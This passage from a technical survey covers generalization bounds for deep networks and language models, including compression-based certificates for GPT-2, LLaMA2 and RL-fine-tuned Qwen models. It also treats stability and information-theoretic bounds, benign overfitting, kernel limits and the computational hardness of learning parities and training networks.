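| Model | Text | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
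| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 models, stored at 2 bits per weight, were the first models in practical use to be certified. Larger models had worse bounds because a model's description grows in proportion to its number of weights, while the amount of text stays the same. In the document-level experiments, the subspace kept descriptions short at every size, and larger models had slightly better bounds than the smallest.

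The left side of the inequality is the expected loss when the contexts of the sampled text stay fixed and only the token that follows each one is redrawn. This differs from the population risk, and bounding it does not limit the loss in new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a low value still requires generalization, since many different tokens can plausibly follow most contexts. They also approximated the quantity for several sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of related models.

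In another of their experiments, a GPT-2 limited to the previous four tokens of context had a bound of 7.9 bits, and one with 1,024 tokens of context had a bound of 7.6 bits. The four-token model had nearly all of the certified advantage over guessing, which suggests that the bound captures little of a model's ability to use long-range context.

### Why the gap should shrink with scale

Developers usually enlarge the training set along with the model. For a fixed amount of computation, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, and scaling at this ratio is known as compute-optimal or Chinchilla scaling. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the generalization gap changes as models grow at this ratio.

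They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes the variance of the loss into account, in the manner of Freedman's inequality. If the loss on each token stays close to what the model itself expects, its average settles down faster than the worst case allows. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter, let

C = (N/D) × b ln 2,

plus a negligible term for the failure probability. C is the length of the model's description, in nats, per training token. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of a rounded and smoothed version of the model, averaged over the training contexts with the next token redrawn, is at most

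training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding gap.

The term C ln V is the description length multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around its expected value under the model. The term √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing, and the rounding gap is the increase in training loss from storing weights at b bits.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so that ln V is about 11, and a compute-optimal model uses 3 bits per parameter. C is then 3 × 0.693/20, or about 0.10, which Finzi and colleagues round up to 1/9. They take Σ and the rounding gap to be about 0.1 each. The penalty, in nats per token, is

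11/9 + 0.1/3 + 1.4/3 + 0.1 = 1.22 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.10 ≈ 1.8.

With a training loss near 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The bound is clearly non-vacuous, but the penalty is nearly as large as the training loss itself. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 3.8 nats to about 2 percent.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. They picked the checkpoints closest to 20 tokens per parameter, interpolating for the two smallest models, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed on it. For the others, the bound, the training loss and the rounding gap all fell with size. Σ fell roughly as 0.27 +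 8337/N^0.54, which is about 0.39 at a billion parameters. This is higher than the 0.1 in the example, but the term is small either way.

However, the two largest terms of the penalty, C ln V and √(2C), depend only on C, which stays constant if the tokens per parameter and the bits per parameter do. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, these terms shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues give an argument for this that doesn't require examining the weights. In their argument, a sender and a receiver each hold the same untrained network. The sender transmits the training text piece by piece, compressed with the current network, and both train on each piece as it arrives. At the end the receiver has the trained network, and the total number of bits sent equals the area under the training loss curve. Most of those bits encode the text, so Finzi and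 colleagues subtract the number needed to encode it with the final network. The remainder is an estimate of the information that training put into the weights.

If the loss follows the usual scaling law, this information grows as about D^0.63, more slowly than the data. C then falls as D^−0.37, so increasing the data tenfold divides C by 2.3. For the Pythia models, the estimate was higher than the simple count of 4 bits per parameter, and the fitted curves don't cross until 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument assumes the shape of the loss curve, so it doesn't explain why trained networks contain so little information.

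Another weakness of the subtraction is that the remainder is not a valid description length, because nobody can rebuild the network from it. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a code that avoids this problem. A student network generates candidate batches of training text from its own predictions, using a known random seed. A teacher network, trained on real text, selects one, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected, which takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. A receiver with the seed and the list of selections can repeat the student's whole training without the teacher.

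The code used about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. In the worked example, this would lower the two largest terms from 1.7 to about 0.7 nats. For models with billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding does no damage. They also report that the gap shrinks as a power of model size. These bounds apply to the student, which imitates the model trained on real text. The code is also far too slow for actual transmission, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it.

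### Average reward after fine-tuning

Next-token loss does not directly measure what users care about, such as whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers prompts, a program checks each answer (for example by running unit tests on code), and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the average reward of the resulting model.

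They treat the randomness of sampled answers as part of the input. A model can choose a token by adding an independent random number from a fixed Gumbel distribution to each token's score and taking the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt and the random numbers, whose distribution doesn't depend on the model. Hoeffding's inequality applies twice, to the draw of the prompts and to the draw of the random numbers.

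Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, let m be the number of training prompts and n the number of answers sampled for each, and let the description of the weight update take C bits. (This C is a total, not a rate per token.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

average reward on new prompts ≥ average reward on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

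The 2 ln C term accounts for marking where the description ends. For 10,000 prompts, an update of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the numerator are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which total 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064. With many answers per prompt, the factor in front is close to 1, so a model that solves 70 percent of its training prompts would solve at least 63.6 percent of new ones from the same source, on average.

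An ordinary low-rank adapter has millions of parameters. Storing five million parameters as 16-bit numbers takes 80 million bits. With 10,000 prompts, this makes the penalty 53, although the reward can't differ by more than 1. Even at one bit per parameter, the penalty is 13. The update has to fit into about 28,800 bits for the penalty to drop below 1, and into about 267 bits for it to drop below 0.1.

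Lamb and colleagues used an update this small for one of the safety judges mentioned earlier. They adapted Llama-Guard-3-8B by training one number for each of its 32 layers. The numbers take 2 bits each, and a scaling factor shared by all layers takes another 16, for a total of 80 bits. A separate factor for each layer would bring the total to 576. They also use a bound that is tighter than the square-root formula when errors are rare. If an 80-bit judge made mistakes on 5 percent of 10,000 labelled examples, their bound would limit its error rate to 8 percent, compared with 11 percent from the square-root formula. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, the tightness of the certificates depended more on the adapter's complexity than on the size of the underlying model.

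Zhu and colleagues needed larger updates, because their tasks were harder. Their pipeline separates learning a skill from describing it:

1. An ordinary adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, learns the task by reinforcement learning. Its size doesn't matter, because the bound depends only on the final update.
2. A student version of the same model, with 3,984 trainable numbers, generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token.
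3. Each of the 3,984 numbers is rounded to one of five values, and a standard compression method encodes the result.

The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. The last column below comes from putting the published sizes into the theorem with 64 answers per prompt, and includes 2.2 points for measuring the reward on only 4,096 of the prompts:

| Task | Training prompts | Size of update (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
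|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 |

The bounds were within 6 to 11 points of the fine-tuned students' accuracy. They exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so they certify a substantial improvement. Without the teacher, the bounds would have been 15 percent lower on average.

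The theorem certifies the rounded student's average reward on further prompts from the same source, and the penalty depends heavily on how that source is defined. The 2.5 million database questions concern only 16,583 databases. For a guarantee that covers questions about new databases, the independent examples are the databases, and the same calculation gives a penalty of more than 40 points.

### Prompts and sparse features

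Developers can also adapt a model without changing any weights, by searching for a prompt that works well. The prompt is then the hypothesis, and its text is the description. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a bound that covers all prompts up to a given length at once, and concludes that the number of examples should be well above the number of tokens in the prompt. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 541 nats to describe. In the Occam bound, this gives a penalty of about 0.16 with 10,000 examples and a vacuous 1.3 with 160.

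A language model can provide a better code, since it gives natural sentences far more probability than random strings. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify online comments as hate speech or not, and searched for prompts with a low bound. Their prior was the probability a language model gives to text that follows a short description of the task. The best result was the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a code length of only 17.4 nats under this prior. With 160 examples and 90 percent confidence, the bound on its error rate was 46.8 percent, and its test error was 11.2 percent. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, with a code length of 83 nats. Its bound was vacuous, and its test error was slightly higher, at 14.1 percent.

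Unlike most of the certificates in this section, this one covers the model as people would use it, because it requires no compression. But its upper bound on error, 46.8 percent, is barely better than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound treats the original model and the autoencoder as fixed and counts only the possible sets of allowed features. It certifies the original model's smoothed loss on 32-token sequences. With 70,000 sequences, the bound was 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, against 17.97.

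Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter bound. For GPT-2, it would add about 0.08 bits to the measured loss, whereas their complexity term adds 7. They defend their approach as a way to explain generalization in terms of a small set of active features. This explanation is poorly supported for GPT-2, whose set contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary. The complexity term is large mainly because the formula counts such sets inefficiently. There are as many ways to choose 24,399 features as to leave out 177, and applying the formula to the 177 would reduce the term to about 1.4 bits.

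### Was the base model independent of the sample?

The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 count every bit of the finished model, so they hold regardless of what text Meta trained it on. The bounds for fine-tuned models count only the bits in the update, because they treat the base model as part of a decoder fixed before the sample was drawn. Lamb and colleagues state that the base model must be independent of the sample.

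Suppose a base model memorized the answers to all 10,000 training prompts during pretraining. It then earns the full reward on those prompts after an update of a few bits, or none, and the formula gives a guaranteed reward close to 1 on new prompts, where the model may do badly. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the prior depends on the sample through the base model.

Qwen3.5's pretraining text may have included many of the questions Zhu and colleagues used, along with the answers, though they don't list this among their work's limitations. Their prompts come from public collections, including well-known tests such as MMLU, and most of these collections were available well before the model's release in February 2026. The low initial accuracy on some tasks is only weak evidence against this, because an answer in the wrong format earns no reward even if it is correct. A small update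 that fixes the format could therefore let the model earn rewards for memorized answers. The same doubt applies to the hate-speech comments, which are also public, and to the web text on which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested their fixed models.

Including the base model in the description would remove the assumption, but Qwen3.5-4B takes 8 billion bits at 2 bits per weight. With 456,285 prompts, the penalty would be about 78. The practical remedy is to use prompts written after the base model was finished. Developers can train on these prompts and certify the result with the same data, which is useful when labels are scarce. If they can set aside 10,000 prompts for testing instead, a direct test of the finished model has a penalty of only 0.012 at δ = 0.05, about a fifth of the 0.064 for the 100-bit update.

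## Bounds that depend on the training algorithm

An Occam bound has the same value for a given network whether the network was found by gradient descent or by guessing. Other bounds depend on how strongly the training algorithm's output is affected by the particular examples it received. The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues are compatible with this approach because they allow tight bounds for learners that are stable enough.

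### Changing one example

Let A(S) be the predictor that an algorithm A learns from a sample S of m examples. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any sample changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which it uses the examples. A learner that ignores its data has ε = 0. The lookup table described at the start has ε = 1, because replacing a harmful message in the table with a different message changes the answer on the original message from right to wrong.

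Stability limits the expected generalization gap:

1. Draw a sample S and one spare example z′ from D. Since A(S) has never seen z′, its expected loss on z′ is the expected population risk.
2. Let S′ be the sample in which z′ replaces some example z. All the examples are independent draws from D, so z and z′ can trade places without changing any probabilities. The expected loss of A(S) on z therefore equals the expected loss of A(S′) on z′.
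3. Averaged over the choice of z, the first of these is the expected training error. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the losses of A(S) and A(S′) on z′. The two samples differ in one example, so this is at most ε.

The argument does not use the number of parameters. However, the result concerns the average gap over all training samples, whereas a PAC guarantee must hold for all but a fraction δ of them. Deriving a high-probability bound from uniform stability requires further theorems.

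Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated ε for stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. Their simplest theorem assumes that the loss on every example is convex in the weights (bowl-shaped, with no separate local dips). It must also be L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr, and β-smooth, meaning that the same move changes the gradient by at most βr. If none of the step sizes α₁, …, α_T is above 2/β, then

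ε ≤ (2L²/m) × (α₁ + … + α_T).

To see why, suppose two training runs have the same starting weights and random choices, but their samples differ in one example. Most steps use an example that the samples share, and under these conditions such a step cannot move the runs further apart. With probability 1/m, a step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2Lα_t to the distance between the runs. Summing these increases bounds the expected distance between the final weights, and the Lipschitz condition converts that into a bound on the expected difference in loss.

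With a constant step size α and E passes over the data, the bound is 2L²αE, because the sample size m cancels out. For L = 1, α = 0.01 and ten passes, it is 0.2 however much data there is. To make the bound shrink as m grows, a developer has to take smaller steps, for example in proportion to 1/√m. Adding a penalty on large weights helps more, because it makes the loss strongly convex and the bound then falls like 1/m for any number of steps.

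### Stability in real training runs

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so two runs can separate even when they use the same example, by a factor of up to 1 + α_tβ per step. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, 5,000 steps allow a factor of about 10^21. Hardt and colleagues therefore require step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t is the number of the step. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually takes a good part of the first pass, and by then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

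ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) / (m − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)).

For 50,000 examples and ten passes, with β, c and L all equal to 1, the bound is 0.04, which would be an excellent guarantee. Raising β to 100 increases the bound to about 9.

Real training breaks most of the theorem's conditions. With c = 1, every step after the first pass over 50,000 examples must be no larger than 0.00002, but developers usually keep the step size within a factor of ten or so of its peak for most of the run. ReLU networks aren't smooth, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on. No finite L covers all settings of the weights, because the gradient for one layer grows with the weights in the others. Language model developers also tend to use adaptive optimizers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Adam, for example, rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

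Better constants would not make uniform stability bounds useful for training runs long enough to fit random labels. Uniform stability must hold for every possible sample, including the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images that Zhang and colleagues used, so any valid ε for such a run must be at least 0.9.

Averaging over samples instead of taking the worst case can avoid this problem. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, do this for momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. Lei and colleagues proved that it worsens stability by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − b)^(3/2), where b is the share of the running sum kept at each step. For the common choice b = 0.9, that is about 32. Their bound needs no Lipschitz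 condition and is lower when the training loss is low during the run, so it can differ between true and random labels. But it requires a smooth convex loss.

### How much the weights reveal about the sample

Another way to measure dependence on the data is the mutual information I(S;W) between the sample S and the learned weights W. Training on a given sample produces a distribution over weights, and P is the average of these distributions over all possible samples. I(S;W) is the average KL divergence between the distribution for one sample and P. The same divergence appears in the PAC-Bayes bound, and P is the prior that makes it smallest on average.

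Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √( I(S;W) / (2m) ).

The theorem also covers unbounded losses if, for every fixed predictor, large losses are about as rare as under a normal distribution. If the weights carry 1,000 nats of information about 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.1. Unlike uniform stability, mutual information depends on the data distribution, so it can be small for true labels and large for random ones. But nobody can compute this information for a large network, because that would require knowing the distribution of trained weights over all possible samples.

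The mutual information between the training set and the trained weights can be infinite even for learners that don't overfit. For example, a program that outputs the average of real-valued measurements reveals infinitely many digits about them. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) solves this problem with a ghost sample. Examples are drawn in m pairs, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. The other members form the ghost sample. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much the trained weights reveal about the tosses to someone who can see all 2m examples. It is at most one bit per pair, and a learner that reveals k of its training examples and nothing else has a CMI of k bits. The expected generalization gap is at most √(2 CMI/m), with CMI in nats, and for a learner with zero training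 error the expected risk is at most 3 CMI/m.

This framework also covers compression schemes, whose CMI is at most k ln(2m). For the rectangle learner, which keeps four of its 1,000 examples, this gives an expected risk of at most 9.1 percent, compared with 2.9 percent from the direct argument.

For networks that memorize, there is a limit to how tight the conditional version can be. Suppose a network always fits its training set exactly and has an expected error rate of r on new data. Whenever it gets one member of a pair wrong, an observer knows that the other was the training example, so the CMI is at least r bits per pair. The small Inception network was wrong on 14 percent of new CIFAR-10 images. For such a network, the square-root bound is at least 44 percent, and the zero-training-error version is at least 30 percent.

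Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, shows that plain mutual information can fail completely to explain an algorithm's success. The paper considers convex, Lipschitz losses over weight vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Stochastic gradient descent gets within ε of the lowest possible risk with on the order of 1/ε² examples, regardless of d. But Livni proves that for every algorithm that learns in this setting, there is a problem on which the mutual information grows in proportion to d, unless the sample size also grows with d.

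The proof uses simple problems in which each example is a vector with entries ±1/√d and the loss is the squared distance between the weights and the example. The best weights are the mean of the distribution, so the learner has to estimate d numbers. Each estimate has little effect on the loss and reveals only a little about the sample, but the information adds up over all d coordinates. For an algorithm that gets within order 1/m of the lowest training loss, the mutual-information bound is at least of order √d/m, while the risk is within order 1/m of the best possible. With 1,000 examples and a million dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the mutual-information bound is at least 1, while the excess risk is at most 0.001. Ordinary uniform convergence would give a bound of about 0.03.

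The theorem is weaker for algorithms known only to reach the general rate of 1/√m. For these, d must exceed m^3.5, which is about 30 billion for 1,000 examples, before the theorem guarantees that the bound is above the true excess risk. According to Livni, adding noise to the weights doesn't help, because the noise either hides too little information or is so large that the algorithm no longer learns.

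### When fitting noise does no harm

When a network fits noisy labels exactly, neither the swapping argument nor any other can correctly bound its generalization gap below the noise level. The training error is zero, but the population risk is at least the noise level because no predictor can foresee the noise in new labels. That risk may still be close to the lowest possible, which researchers call benign overfitting.

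Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and labels that contain noise with variance σ². Fitting the noise adds the following to the expected squared error on new inputs:

| Number of features p | Added error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0σ² |
| 990 | 110σ² |
| 1,010 | 111σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² |

Near p = 1,000 there are only just enough features to fit the training data exactly, and the fit needs huge weights to match the noise. With more features there are many exact fits, and the learner in the table picks the one with the smallest weight vector. Gradient descent from zero weights finds this fit because every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the smallest fit is the only exact fit that is such a combination. Researchers have seen the same rise and second fall in test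 error, called double descent, as neural networks grow past the size at which they can just fit the training set.

Having many features does not guarantee low risk. With 10,000 equal features, the smallest fit recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight, because it spreads the signal over all of them. Suppose instead that ten strong features with variance 1 carry the signal, alongside 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001. The weak parts of any two inputs are almost at right angles, so the learner can use them to absorb the noise in each training label separately, with little effect on new inputs. The added error is about (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000)σ², or 2 percent of σ². The weak features also act like a small weight penalty, which shrinks the strong weights by about 1 percent.

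Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler gave the general condition in 2020. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Let k be the smallest number for which λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … is at least a constant times mλ_{k+1}, and let

R = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …),

which is roughly the number of weak directions. The added error is of order σ²(k/m + m/R). Fitting noise is therefore harmless if k is much smaller than m and R is much larger. To keep the signal intact, the sum of all the variances must also be much smaller than mλ₁. If the variances fall like 1/i², for example, k is proportional to m and the noise does lasting damage.

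*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) uses benign overfitting to mark where stability no longer explains generalization. It compares the predictions, rather than the weights, of two training runs whose samples differ in one example. Suppose each step multiplies the existing difference by at most a_t and adds at most b_t. Unrolling this gives a certificate, which is the sum over all steps of b_t times the product of the later a's. If a_t = 0.9 throughout, the certificate never exceeds ten times the largest b_t. A small certificate implies a small expected gap if the runs share their starting point and random choices, and the difference in predictions controls the difference in loss. However, Katende sketches a proof that for some regression problems with benign overfitting, the certificate cannot be small for typical samples.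 With noisy labels, part of this already follows from the swapping argument, since the gap itself is not small.

### Very wide networks

Linear regression is relevant to deep networks because a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Arthur Jacot and colleagues described this limit in 2018. Under squared loss, one small gradient step of size η changes the network's output f(x) by approximately

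−(η/m) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ),

where K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step on one input affects the output on another. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays nearly constant. Training is then a kernel method, a form of linear regression with a fixed set of features, and statisticians already have sharp error rates for such methods.

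Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, transferred these rates to ordinary fully connected deep networks of finite width. The excess risk under both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent is of order

m^(−2s/(2s+q)),

up to logarithms, which is the best rate any method can guarantee under the same conditions. Here s measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's set of functions is. The theorem assumes squared loss, inputs of length 1, a smooth bounded activation function (which excludes ReLU), a random output layer that training leaves unchanged, and 2s + q above 1.

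It also assumes an extremely wide network. For s = 1/2 and q = 1, the rate is 1/√m, and gradient descent needs a width of order d × m^2.5, where d is the number of input values. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is more than 10^15 units per layer, not counting a constant factor that grows exponentially with depth. The number of training steps must be of order √m, so training stops before the network fits the data exactly.

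This infinite-width limit leaves out feature learning. The architecture and random starting weights fix the kernel before training, so a hidden unit can't learn to respond to useful features such as fur or wheels in photographs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that whether features are learned depends on how the starting weights and step sizes change with width. One choice freezes the features in the infinite-width limit, and another lets them evolve. They consider feature learning essential for most tasks, so results for the frozen case may do little to explain why real networks perform well.

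### A kernel that changes during training

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, let the kernel change during training. They follow the network's outputs on the training set along the path that training took, and divide the possible directions of error into two groups. The signal channel contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir contains the rest. Error in the reservoir produced no change in the weights, so it cannot have affected any test prediction. This result assumes infinitely small gradient steps, a network whose output is twice differentiable in the weights, and a loss that is convex in the outputs.

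Under squared loss, the change in the test outputs is also an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs. In one experiment, the predicted and actual changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991, even though the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size.

Noise can also enter the signal channel. Litman and Guo argue that training on small random batches suppresses this noise, because real patterns push the weights the same way in every batch, while random differences between batches partly cancel. Over a training time T, the effect of a pattern grows like T and that of the random differences like √T. The proof assumes that the variation between batches is bounded and that gradients in noise directions change little when two examples are replaced. The second assumption is itself a stability condition.

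Litman and Guo present benign overfitting as noise that sits in the reservoir. But under squared loss, error in the reservoir remains as training error, so a network that fits every label exactly has no error there. The exact version of their result therefore can't explain why fitted noise is harmless. The theory also gives no sample size in advance, because the two groups of directions are known only after training. It does lead to a practical method, a variant of Adam that updates a parameter only when its gradients agree sufficiently within a batch. In their experiments, this variant made grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, happen five times sooner.

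### Predicting averages

Simon and colleagues expect work on training dynamics to grow into a science they call learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. It would predict coarse quantities, such as a network's average loss, from its architecture, data, task and learning rule. They say they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. As evidence that such a science is emerging, they cite solvable models, limits such as infinite width, the regular way loss falls with scale, and the similar representations that different networks learn.

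Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the gradient steps. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Under the scaling that keeps features evolving, it stays nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a small model and use it for a large one. But the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical sizes. Simon and colleagues also list large gaps. Nobody can yet calculate in advance how fast loss will fall with scale, or explain why Adam outperforms plain stochastic gradient descent on language models.

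*Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some theory will emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It considers learning-rate scaling the one notable application, and says engineers could have found it by experiment or with a toy model. It also objects that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so it cannot be used for auditing. One commenter concluded instead that the missing piece is a theory of data. The reviewer replied that generalization also depends on the learner's preferences, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works in the area and likes the programme, concedes that understanding what optimizers do has not yet explained why networks generalize.

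The criticism about usefulness seems fair for now, but accurate predictions could help with assurance. A reliable law for how error falls with data would be a better answer to the sample-complexity question than a bound that requires billions of examples. If a finished model missed its predicted loss, its developers would know that something in the data or training had changed. Simon and colleagues also hope that the theory will give regulators clearer terms for describing AI systems and put interpretability research on firmer foundations.

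Such a prediction has no failure probability δ, however, and past accuracy is the only reason to trust it on a new kind of model. It also concerns only aggregates such as average loss, so it does not distinguish between two language models with the same average loss when only one of them helps a user plan an attack.

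## What is proved for particular architectures, and at what computational cost

Most of the bounds so far concern the number of examples and take the trained network as given. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time. Parity functions are the standard case of a problem that needs few examples but, as far as anyone knows, an infeasible amount of computation.

### Parity functions

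In the parity problem, the inputs are strings of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret set are 1. There are 2^n such functions, one for each possible set. For n = 100, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula for the realizable case requires 1,479 examples. If the inputs are uniformly random, 107 examples are enough to identify the secret set. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a given wrong parity fits all 107 examples with probability 2^−107, and the chance that any wrong parity fits them all is below 1 percent.

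Without noise, the secret set is also easy to compute. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, one for each bit, that indicate which bits belong to the set. Gaussian elimination solves the system in about n³ operations, or a million for n = 100.

If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, fewer than 1,000 examples still identify the set, since the true parity agrees with about 90 percent of the labels and every other parity with about half. But elimination adds equations together, and the errors accumulate until the result is close to random. Another method is to draw 100 examples repeatedly until all their labels are correct, which takes about 38,000 attempts. With 1,000 bits, it takes about 10^46 attempts. The best known general algorithm, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n), and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on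 the assumption that no fast algorithm exists.

Gradient descent has trouble even without noise. A gradient computed on a large batch is an average over examples, so it estimates an expected value. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, from the 1990s, describes learners that use the data only in this way. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and gets back its expected value, with an error of up to τ. For parities on uniform inputs, one can count how little each answer reveals:

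1. Write the label y as ±1. Then q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x) for some functions a and b. The expected value of a doesn't depend on the secret set, so only the correlation between b and the secret parity carries information.
2. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of b's correlations with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1.
3. At most 1/τ² parities therefore have a correlation with b above τ. For all the others, the expected value of a is an acceptable answer, and the learner can't tell them apart.

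With a tolerance of τ = 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query rules out at most a million of the 10^30 parities on 100 bits, so the learner needs about 10^24 queries. Each gradient step on a network with a billion parameters uses a billion queries, so training needs about 10^15 steps, whatever the architecture.

The argument depends on the error in the answers. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples, with enough numerical precision, can imitate any polynomial-time learner if someone designs the network for that purpose, though nobody trains such networks. Networks can also learn parities of only a few bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks learn parities of k secret bits out of n in a number of steps that grows roughly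 like n^O(k).

### What makes training hard

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output, can fit a given training set. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

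Some authors cite this result for modern networks, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, note that it is unclear how to extend it from threshold units to ReLUs. They prove separately that minimizing squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU, even to within a large factor. When a perfect fit exists, linear programming can find it for one ReLU, but finding it for two or more is still NP-hard. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places the general training problem in a class that is probably harder still, along with deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) attributes this extra hardness to multiplying adjustable parameters by activations. Verifying a network of purely linear units is easy when its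 weights are known exactly, but falls in the same hard class when they are known only to within tiny ranges.

These theorems concern finding the best network of a fixed small size on worst-case data. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, but that a polynomial-time algorithm can fit the data if the first hidden layer is wide enough. A learner may also return a different kind of predictor from the one that produced the labels, which is called improper learning. A proof that a class is hard to learn must rule out improper learners too, and according to Goel and colleagues, it can't rest on P ≠ NP alone without conflicting with other beliefs about complexity.

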